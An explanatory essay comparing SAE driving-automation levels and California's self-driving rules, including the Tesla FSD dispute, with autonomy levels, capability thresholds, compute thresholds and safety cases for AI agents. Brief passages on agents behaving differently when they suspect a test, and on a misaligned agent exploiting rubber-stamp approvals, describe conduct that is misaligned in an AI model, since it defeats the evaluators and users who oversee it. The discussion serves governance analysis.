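# What AI governance can learn from the SAE driving-automation levels and self-driving car regulation

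## The SAE levels and what happens when law relies on them

Self-driving cars were among the first AI systems that governments regulated as a danger to life. Officials had to decide which vehicles the rules should cover and what a company must show before putting one on a public road. People who write about AI policy now face much the same decisions about AI models and agents, and some cite the car rules as a template while others cite them as a warning.

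The most familiar piece of those rules is a scale of six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). It comes from SAE J3016, a document of about forty pages that SAE International, a society of vehicle engineers, first issued in January 2014. In July 2013, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation that included its own scale. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), SAE's task force adopted most of the German scale, added a level for full automation and wrote supporting definitions. SAE revised the document in 2016, 2018 and April 2021, the last time jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes an equivalent text. California still cited the April 2021 edition when it rewrote its self-driving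 rules in April 2026.

### How the levels work

The scale uses a few defined terms. The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, speeding up and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning maneuvers and signaling to others. It excludes choosing a destination or departure time. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or areas. *Fallback* is what the human or the system does when the automation fails or reaches the limits of that domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, for example on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

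SAE then sorts each feature with five questions. The first is whether the system handles steering or speed on a sustained basis; if it handles neither, the feature is Level 0. The second is whether it handles both at once; if it handles only one, it is Level 1. The third is whether it also watches the road and responds to objects and events; if it leaves part of this to the driver, it is Level 2. The fourth is whether it also performs the fallback; if it needs a person for that, it is Level 3. The fifth is whether its operational design domain has limits; if it does, the feature is Level 4, and if not, it is Level 5.

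| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Human | Human | Human | A car whose only automation is emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | Human and system | Human | Human | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead |
| 2, partial | System | Human | Human | A highway feature that holds lane and distance while the driver supervises |
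| 3, conditional | System | System | Human, when the system asks | A traffic-jam feature for freeways that hands back when traffic clears |
| 4, high | System | System | System | A driverless taxi that operates only within a set part of a city |
| 5, full | System | System | System | A car that can go anywhere a typically skilled human could drive it |

Emergency braking counts as Level 0 because it acts only briefly and leaves the driver's job unchanged. The levels apply to individual features, so one car might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway feature and Level 4 valet parking. Its level at any moment depends on which feature is on.

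The SAE scale describes how driving is divided between the human and the car, not how safely or skillfully the car drives. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, because nobody aboard has to watch or take over. As SAE International points out, a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology, even though its level is lower. This can happen because the scale combines who does the driving and under what conditions into a single number. SAE did this for simplicity, but it says that an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 must give the operational design domain along with the level.

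The roles also describe what people are supposed to do, whatever they do in practice. A driver who ignores the road under cruise control is still the driver. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel with a Level 3 feature on is still the person who has to respond to a request to take over.

### Design intent and the purpose of the scale

SAE presents the levels only as a classification. The document "imposes no requirements", and failing the definition of Level 4 does not imply that a feature is unsafe. The numbers are also not a ranking. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2, and fractional levels such as 2.5 are mistakes. But the history at the back of the document lists a "step-wise progression through the levels" among SAE's changes to the German scale, which gives readers some reason to treat the numbers as a ladder.

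For lawmakers, it matters more that the manufacturer assigns a feature's level. SAE says no complete set of tests could identify or verify the level, because it expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A feature designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle. Likewise, a feature designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, and SAE calls it "incorrect" to label it Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it.

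SAE also wanted lawmakers to use the scale, and its listed purposes include settling "questions of scope" in laws and regulations. There is no contradiction when a legislature uses the levels to describe the kind of machine a rule covers. Relying on the levels is harder when they determine who bears a costly duty, because the company that would bear it also supplies the information that determines whether it applies.

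### California's testing rules

California made the levels a trigger of this kind. Its legislature passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2012 and left the details to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Under the rules in the DMV's 2018 *Order to Adopt*, an "autonomous test vehicle" is one whose technology makes it capable of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5, as SAE defined them in September 2016. Having an employee on board to monitor the car does not change its status. But the definition excludes driver-assistance systems that cannot perform the whole driving task "without the constant control or active monitoring of a natural person". An unfinished automated driving system (SAE's term for a system at Levels 3 to 5) also needs constant monitoring, so a car with such a system can fit both the definition and the exclusion.

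Suppose two firms put nearly identical software on California roads, each with a person at the wheel who watches and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Firm A calls its car a Level 4 test vehicle. Under the 2018 rules, it must first test the car in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads. It then needs a permit, which costs $3,600 for up to ten cars and twenty drivers, and proof that it can pay $5 million in damages. It must identify each car to the DMV under penalty of perjury and certify that its test drivers are competent, and it may not charge for rides. It must also report crashes and disengagements to the state. A disengagement is when the automation switches off or a person takes over.

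Firm B calls its software a Level 2 feature that requires an attentive driver, and sells it to the public. A pedestrian could not tell the two cars apart, but Firm B needs no testing permit and does not have to file those reports with the state. Federal crash-reporting rules, which also distinguish Level 2 from the higher levels, may still apply to it.

The difference matters for safety as well as for paperwork. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on autonomous vehicle safety, argued in a blog post (Koopman 2021) that the two firms must justify being on the road in different ways. A company that tests a Level 4 system relies on skilled safety drivers, while a company that sells a Level 2 feature has to show that ordinary customers will be safe with it even after they grow complacent. A firm is doing one or the other, he writes, and "you can't have it both ways".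 On this view, Firm B's label commits it to a demanding claim about human attention, but Firm B doesn't have to support that claim under California's testing rules.

### The dispute over Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla took Firm B's position. By 2021 it was letting selected customers use a beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) on public roads, and it had told the DMV in a letter that FSD was a Level 2 feature. The DMV at first agreed. *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*, from techyes, quotes a letter in which the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, wrote that the agency reached this conclusion after attending several demonstrations, including one in November 2020, and consulting experts at the University of California, Berkeley.

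In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2021) thought that the testing rules still applied. He separated a system's functional level, which is what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. He agreed that FSD was functionally driver assistance and needed an attentive human. But its name showed that the goal was full automation, and the word "beta" showed that it was still in development. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that internal testing could not cover every hardware configuration in all conditions, "hence public beta". Tesla had chosen the customers and told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately, which is close to what California law expects of a test driver. The law also allows test drivers who are not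 employees, if the manufacturer designates them.

The statute covers technology with the "capability to drive" without human control or monitoring. Smith read this phrase to include systems that can drive by themselves but cannot yet do so safely. If it excluded every system that still needs a human, he argued, the legislature's provisions for testing with a driver would apply to nothing. He had made the same case against Uber in 2016, when it tested cars in California without following the testing requirements. At that time, he considered Tesla's Autopilot a different and less clear case, partly because Tesla did not then call its cars self-driving and its customers were on the road mainly to get somewhere.

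Koopman reached a similar conclusion from SAE's text. If Tesla's design intent was a car that would eventually need no driver, then FSD was a Level 4 feature under test, whatever the current instructions said. He inferred that intent from the product's name, promotional videos and Tesla's statements about future robotaxis. With William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, he then applied the argument to California law. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021), they concluded that FSD Beta qualified as Level 3 or 4, that Tesla's own label let the company avoid stricter oversight, and that using customers as beta testers would break the law once the label was corrected. They urged other states to reclassify the software too, and proposed that Tesla and the DMV work together to qualify the testers.

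Tesla publicly answered that its features "require a fully attentive driver". That is true, but a Level 4 test car requires one too. Tesla had a stronger argument in the wording of the rules. California's regulations cited the 2016 edition of J3016, and as Smith acknowledged, SAE's sentence about test drivers appears only in later editions. A company's design intent is also hard to prove if the company disputes it, and Tesla could say that the feature it was selling and the one it hoped to sell later were separate products with separate intents. Smith's point about the purpose of the statute seems the hardest to rebut, since it does not depend on how anyone reads J3016.

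The DMV reopened the question in January 2022. Shekhawat and Kalia, reporting for Reuters, quoted its reasons: recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, open federal investigations and "the opinions of other experts in this space". If the DMV decided the cars were autonomous, Tesla would have to disclose its disengagement data and every crash on public roads, including those under manual control. Gordon wrote that the DMV would then make sure Tesla had the right permits.

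The case that the DMV pursued to a decision was about Tesla's advertising. Auto Dealer Today's *California DMV Accuses Tesla of Exaggerating Hands-free Driving Software Capabilities* (2022) reported an accusation in August 2022, although the DMV's releases date its filings to November 2023. Tesla replied that the department had known about the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability since the company began using them, in 2014 and 2016. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla also invoked its right to free speech. An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licenses for 30 days each.

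On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's finding that both names were misleading, but it reduced the penalty. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the department had permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and given Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

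This decision left open whether Tesla should have had a testing permit for FSD, though its reasoning suggests that Tesla didn't need one. Part of the DMV's evidence was a line on Tesla's website about a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Koopman takes a sentence like that as evidence of design intent, and so of Level 4. The DMV treated it as a false description, because cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla published it and still could not in 2025. The two readings are compatible under Smith's distinction, since a system can be intended for Level 4 and function at Level 2. But when a regulator stresses how little a car can do, the manufacturer can use that to argue that it doesn't need a permit.

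### What changed in 2026

Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and on February 17, 2026, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company would keep its licenses. Tesla had already sued the DMV, alleging in a February 13 complaint that the agency had "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

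The Level 2 label still affected how California regulated Tesla. In July 2025 Tesla started what it called a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area. A Reuters report in NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock* described it as a chauffeur service whose human drivers use FSD. In a March 2026 interview reported by Electrek (2026), Tsen, an official at the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing, called Tesla's technology "a level two system". She said the company runs the service on the kind of permit that limousine firms hold. She also believed that Tesla had no DMV permit, but Reuters found that it held the entry-level one, for testing with a safety driver.

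Tesla has hardly used that permit. According to CBT News, it has reported no autonomous test miles in California since 2019 and only 562 since 2016. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the rules that the state adopted on April 28, 2026. A company must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy light vehicles commercially. The label therefore spares Tesla the reports but also leaves it without the test record it would need to run a driverless service.

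The new rules also change which vehicles are covered. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* of 2026 applies to any vehicle that is capable of Level 3, 4 or 5 operation or "designed with the goal of" it, so the level a developer is aiming for now counts. The rules cite the April 2021 edition of J3016, which contains the sentence about test drivers that the 2016 edition lacked. In deciding whether a vehicle qualifies, the DMV can now consider the manufacturer's own label alongside other evidence, because it "may rely on any relevant information", such as demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media coverage.

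This answers most of Smith, Widen and Koopman's objections but makes the rules less predictable. A company can no longer be sure of its status from its own engineering documents, and the DMV has to judge what the company is aiming at, which it found hard to do with FSD. The department also dropped disengagement reports, which in its judgment "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), test operators will instead report the cases in which a driver had to step in after a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. Firm A's old reports were therefore less informative than they seemed, though Firm B's customers produced no such record at all.

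### What the levels achieved

Despite these problems with classification, regulators and industry still use SAE's vocabulary. California's 2026 definitions of the dynamic driving task, fallback and minimal risk condition follow SAE's almost word for word, and the DMV changed its definitions of remote drivers and remote assistants to match J3016 after companies complained of a mismatch. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) calls J3016 "the leading standards document for driving automation systems". The international association of car manufacturers also aligned its own scale with SAE's. A German lawyer, a Californian official and an engineer at a robotaxi company can therefore mean the same thing by "fallback". SAE advises against the everyday terms "self-driving" and "autonomous" because people apply them to anything from a car with no driver to one that needs constant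 supervision. The Tesla advertising case was about that kind of confusion.

The scale also drew a usable line between a human who is driving and one who is not. With a Level 2 feature on, the person behind the wheel is the driver and has to watch the road. At Level 3, the system drives while it is engaged, and the person has to be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the person is a passenger and may go to sleep. Designers of similar scales for AI systems have used J3016 as a model, and this division of work between person and machine is the part that served car regulators best. Even in the dispute over FSD, Tesla and its critics agreed on what a Level 2 driver has to do, but disagreed about whether Tesla's customers were Level 2 drivers or test drivers for something else.

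## Autonomy and capability levels as a basis for AI rules

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, often many in sequence, to complete a task for a user. Several researchers have proposed sorting agents much as SAE sorts driving features, by how much of the work is left to a person. A law or company policy could then set requirements for an agent based on its *autonomy level*. Another option is a *capability threshold*, which triggers added safeguards or duties once tests show that a model can do something specific, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Lawmakers can also use a rough proxy for ability, usually the amount of computation used to train the model.

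These triggers differ in who controls them and how outsiders can check them. Developers choose an agent's autonomy level when they design it, and users can often change it in the settings. An outsider can check the level by reading the agent's code or recording how often the agent stops to ask for help. Developers have less direct control over a model's capabilities and discover many of them through tests, which an outside evaluator can repeat if the developer grants access. Training compute is the easiest to verify because a regulator can calculate it from records of the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without running the model.

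One model can power both a chatbot that drafts emails and an agent that sends them. Its training compute is the same in both products, but the agent's user may never see an email before it goes out.

### Scales modeled on the driving levels

In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed an early scale that ranked AI systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scale rated narrow and general systems separately. The Go-playing program AlphaGo was a narrow Virtuoso, but general systems had reached only "Emerging", the level of an unskilled human (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025).

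Kasirzadeh and Gabriel model their autonomy scale, from A.0 to A.5, closely on SAE's, but they add three scales that SAE lacks. *Efficacy* is how much an agent can change its surroundings. It rises as the agent moves from simulations to settings where people carry out its suggestions, and then to the physical world. *Goal complexity* is how far the agent can break a goal into parts and balance them. *Generality* is the range of tasks it can handle.

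A Waymo robotaxi scores A.4 for autonomy, because it drives without human control but may ask for remote help in unusual cases. It scores 4 out of 5 for efficacy, because it moves among people and its mistakes are hard to undo, and 4 for goal complexity, because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort. It scores only 2 for generality, because it only drives. The extra scales matter because a rule based on autonomy alone would treat AlphaGo the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools. Both score A.3, but AlphaGo can affect nothing outside a board game, while Claude could operate a computer.

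These scores are the two researchers' own judgments. They describe the efficacy scale as a heuristic and say the field still needs consistent ways to measure all four properties.

### One task at two levels

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use a single scale based on what the user does. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. A very capable agent can therefore have a low level of autonomy if it is designed to consult its user before every action.

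| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | OpenAI's web-browsing agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Devin, a coding agent |
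| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can switch the agent off | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, its tools and the computer it works on are the same at every level. At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user hands the reading and summarizing to the agent but does the data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article.

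At Level 4, the user specifies in advance which actions need approval, and the agent shows its plan only for information. It asks for passwords at login screens but skips any other articles it cannot open. It chooses the datasets itself. Before writing the report, it proposes a format, which the user can accept or reject. The user makes far fewer of the choices that shape the answer than at Level 2, though the model is no more capable.

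### Certificates and assisted evaluations

Developers who choose an agent's autonomy level can misstate it. Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate*, which sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. To get one, a developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a stated level. The outside body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. It runs its own private tests and either issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or case. The certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer has to renew it after changing any of these, though a minor change could get a faster review.

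They suggest measuring the level with an *assisted evaluation*, which finds the least help an agent needs to pass a set of tasks. Testers set a pass mark and first run the agent with no user. If it passes, it is Level 5. If it fails, a standby user begins to approve or reject its actions, as at Level 4. If it still fails, the user starts giving advice, as at Level 3, and so on down the scale. This could take five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect and working up or down.

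Having someone other than the developer assign an agent's level, based on its behavior, is an improvement on J3016, which lets developers assign levels to their own systems. A tester who examined Tesla's Full Self-Driving this way would have recorded how much the driver had to do, whatever Tesla called the feature.

But the evaluation measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate concerns how much help it is designed to seek. An agent that never asks permission and often makes mistakes would fail the first round. If it passed once someone corrected it, testers could give it a lower level than a reliable agent that also works alone. If duties rise with the level, the less reliable agent would face lighter rules. Testers could avoid this by also checking whether the agent waits for its user, which the autonomy case is supposed to show.

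Feng and colleagues report no trial of either procedure, so it is unclear how much certification would cost or whether two testers would reach the same level. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which an AI model reads transcripts of finished tasks and scores how much steering the user had to do. Questions about things only the user could know are not penalized. However, a test score may become inaccurate after deployment. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) warns that developers cannot guarantee a calibrated range of autonomy once an agent is in use, because language models behave partly at random and new tasks keep appearing. It recommends measuring autonomy continuously during operation. Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test, which is also a problem for AI safety cases.

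### Reading the code and scoring the risk

An inspector can learn something about an agent's autonomy without running it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined the code that connects the language model to its tools and users in ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents. They scored five things: which actions the agent can take, how isolated its environment is, whether its interactions have a limit, when it consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

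Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for human involvement, and eight got the highest score for actions. The three raters agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For actions, kappa was only 0.30, partly because developers can add tools that do not appear in the toolkit's own settings. This low agreement is a serious weakness for a regulator, since what an agent can do largely determines how much harm it can cause. Code inspection takes few resources and avoids the danger of running an unsafe agent, but it misses behavior that emerges only in use. It would work best as a first check before an assisted evaluation.

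Some newer schemes make autonomy one part of a wider risk score. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) has an assessor pick one of Feng's levels and rate the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how reversible its actions are and how many people they could affect. Level 5 autonomy puts the agent in the top risk tier, and so does a 3 on any single dimension. An agent with low autonomy can therefore still reach the top tier if it has a dangerous capability. The drawback is that many agents qualify for that tier. Long-term memory scores a 3, so an agent that remembers past sessions is placed there even if it can only read public documents. Organizations also use ARC to rate agents they built themselves, which brings back the problem of self-assigned levels.

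*Soei* (2026) proposes a different use of levels for coding agents, as permissions that depend on evidence rather than on the developer's intent. An agent starts by suggesting code for a person to apply, and can work up to merging and deploying software unattended. It gains each level for a particular class of tasks by meeting set targets in tests, and loses the level automatically if its results worsen, for example after a model upgrade.

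### Problems with autonomy levels as a trigger

A driving level means little without its operational design domain. A robotaxi company can describe that domain with a map, a speed limit and a list of weather conditions, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no equivalent. Organizations can create one by restricting what an agent may access. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), the "validity domain" of a policy takes the place of the operational design domain, and restoring the system to a stable state takes the place of pulling over. This could work for a company's internal software, but it works less well for an agent with a browser and an email account, because nobody can undo the effects of a sent email.

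Agents may also fail to notice when a task is beyond them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, ran commands on a computer and managed files by themselves. It places them only at Level 2 of Mirsky's six-level scale because they could not reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence and hand it back. An SAE Level 3 car must similarly recognize when it needs the driver to take over. An agent can therefore rank low on Mirsky's scale partly because it lacks a safety feature, and a rule that relaxed requirements at low levels would wrongly relax them for such an agent.

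Another difficulty is that an agent's settings and tools can change after it is certified. In AutoGen, one parameter controls whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never, so a developer can turn a closely supervised agent into an unsupervised one by changing one word. Feng and colleagues note that giving an agent the ability to change a database could invalidate its certificate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask at what point a modified agent becomes a different agent, and they favor regularly reassessing each deployment. A regulator could not keep up with every configuration of a popular model. It could require developers to lock an agent's settings at the certified maximum, though this would be hard to enforce on open-source software.

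A level also describes the user's assigned role, but people do not always perform it. Koopman's worry about complacent drivers also applies to someone who clicks "approve" fifty times a day. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an open question at Level 4 and add that a misaligned agent, one pursuing aims its user does not share, could exploit it to win approval for riskier actions. Some users may not know their role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

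Even an attentive user may not reduce the risk much. Feng and colleagues imagine a company testing whether agents can earn money on their own, an ability that some safety policies have treated as a warning sign. A Level 5 agent succeeds and a Level 4 agent fails, which makes the Level 4 agent look safer. But if it failed only because it needed one click of approval, the two agents pose similar risks, because anyone who wants the money will give it.

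Some scoring formulas build in this mistake. *Recursive Governance* (2026) multiplies an agent's impact score (up to 10) by its autonomy score (up to 5). The risk score is 0.6 times that product plus 0.4 times a score for access to tools (up to 20). An agent with the maximum impact and tool scores but an autonomy score of 1 gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which puts it in the lowest of three risk tiers, below the 15.2 cutoff for the middle tier. With an autonomy score of 5, it would get 38, the highest possible score. Yet the approvals required at the lower autonomy level would barely hinder a user who means harm.

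Autonomy levels seem better suited to deciding how people must supervise an agent, and who is responsible for it, than to deciding whether it is dangerous enough to regulate. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels for assigning liability for accidents, modeled on British law, under which the person in a self-driving car is not criminally liable for how it drives. At the lower levels, liability would stay mostly with the user, and it would shift toward developers as the user loses control. The SAE levels are likewise best at establishing who was supposed to be watching. But assigning liability this way gives developers a reason to add approval prompts that nobody reads, so a court would have to ask whether the user had a realistic chance to prevent the harm.

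### What triggers AI rules now

Company policies for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, rely mainly on capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, sets four thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. This threshold depends partly on how heavily an organization relies on the system and what the system can access, so it takes some account of where the system operates. The fourth covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate research, with a current focus on AI research.

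Developers cannot avoid a capability threshold by telling users to pay attention, which was the main loophole in the driving levels, because the threshold depends on what the model can do. But capabilities can also be hard to determine. Anthropic considers its research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

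*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a document dated one day earlier, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed an unredacted report from August and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

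It makes sense to act on expectations because by the time benchmarks reveal an acceleration, the research behind it is already finished. California's 2026 testing rules for cars also take a developer's goals into account, but there a public agency makes the judgment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers can criticize it, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing some of the forecasts that the public would need to check the judgment.

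Anthropic also writes the thresholds it applies. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and new weapons. Some revision is reasonable while the science is young, but a carmaker cannot rewrite the definition of Level 2 for its own feature. Crossing a threshold also has less automatic effect than a legal trigger would. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally.

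Legislators have preferred to set thresholds by training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26, as did the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed that June. Developers cannot change the amount of compute a model was trained with by adding a label, a setting or an approval button, and nobody has to guess what they intend. Compute thresholds therefore avoid the disputes over classification that California's car regulators faced.

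A training-compute threshold shares a weakness with the SAE levels, because a single number leaves out the conditions of use. A model that answers trivia and one that runs a power station's software can be trained with the same amount of compute. The threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. To explain what doubling the rate of progress would mean, Anthropic uses a hypothetical year in which training methods become three times as efficient. At that pace, two years of progress would let a developer match an older model trained with 10^26 operations using about a ninth of the computation, well below California's threshold. Compute works as a simple first filter if legislators keep adjusting the threshold, but it cannot determine which safeguards a particular system needs.

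Legislators have drawn on company policies for the rest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for all three laws. A law may therefore apply to a developer because of how much compute it uses for training, and the developer may then manage its risks with capability thresholds it sets itself.

Anthropic itself now relies less on levels. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy matched levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels, and the company committed to pause if it could not put the next set in place in time. The version released in February 2026 still uses thresholds, but instead of matching each one with a set of protections, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument at each threshold that the risk is under control. Anthropic's reason is that it cannot yet specify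 in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections will be enough.

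## Safety cases: UL 4600 and its counterpart for frontier AI

The argument that Anthropic now recommends at each threshold resembles what engineers in older industries call a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms wrote safety cases long before anyone wrote one for a self-driving car. A safety case requires the company to work out what its system needs and show its reasoning, whereas under rules based on levels or thresholds, whoever writes the rules decides in advance what each kind of system needs.

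### How the argument works

A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that a driverless taxi is at least as safe as a competent human driver on the city streets of Phoenix in dry weather. The streets and weather are the claim's scope, which for a car is called the operational design domain. Nobody can test such a broad claim directly, so the safety case splits it into sub-claims that would together make it true. One might be that the taxi avoids hitting pedestrians at night, which could depend on smaller claims that the sensors detect a person in dark clothing from 80 meters away, that the car can stop within that distance, and that it slows down if dirt blocks a sensor.

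Each of the smallest claims needs evidence, such as track tests, braking measurements or a record of what the car did when engineers covered a sensor. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the sub-claims and the sub-claims to the top claim. A reviewer can object that the evidence is poor, for instance because every test dummy was standing upright. The argument can also be incomplete even when the tests are sound, for instance because no sub-claim covers a person lying in the road.

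### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, lists what the safety case of an autonomous product must cover. For each topic, a company must make its argument or explain why the topic does not apply. The standard contains no driving test or maximum crash rate. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes it, gives examples of questions for trucks, such as what happens if mud covers a sensor or a pedestrian suddenly enters the road. In the safety case for a whole fleet, the company answers thousands of these questions, including what evidence supports the truck's response and how much risk remains.

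UL 4600 calls for companies to keep checking the safety case after release, using safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the case. Suppose a company's safety case assumes that its car brakes hard without reason less than once every 10,000 miles. The company counts these events on the road, and if the rate is higher, the assumption was wrong even if nobody has crashed.

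Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, describes the standard's two kinds of review in Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Experts on the development team assess the technical substance. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company, then mainly checks that the safety case is complete and that a reader can trace each claim to its support. The company does not have to show the safety case to the public or any third party. The assessment report records how far the company met the standard without revealing the safety argument.

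UL 4600 requires no particular technology or design, which is Koopman's answer to the worry that a standard would come too early and lock in outdated technology. Companies can extend their safety cases to cover unusual features of their vehicles, and can still use established engineering standards within those cases. Koopman also expected a new edition every year or two, with time for companies to adapt. The drawback of this flexibility is that outsiders can know a company followed UL 4600 and still be unable to judge whether its safety case is any good. Following the standard is also voluntary, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*.

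### Bills and regulations that require a safety case

Two bills in the US Congress would make safety cases compulsory. One of them, a transportation funding bill called the BUILD America 250 Act, would require them for trucks and other commercial vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. According to Sidley Austin's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, a manufacturer would have to argue that its vehicle provides "an equivalent or greater level of safety" compared with a human-driven one, and would then certify its own compliance. School buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials would still need a human on board.

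A House committee approved the bill 62 to 2 on May 22, 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). But the full House had neither debated nor voted on it by November 6, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026), written for an advocacy group that opposes the bill. Davis thought a vote unlikely before the new Congress in January, though the committee's expected next chair wants to use the text as a starting point.

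The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), applies to vehicles of any size. As introduced, it would prohibit a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system without a safety case showing that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". The safety case would include the operational design domain, the hazard analysis and the criteria the company used to judge performance. The manufacturer would give it to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, on request. The bill takes its definitions of Levels 3 to 5 from the April 2021 edition of J3016, so a company that successfully labels its software Level 2 would not need a safety case.

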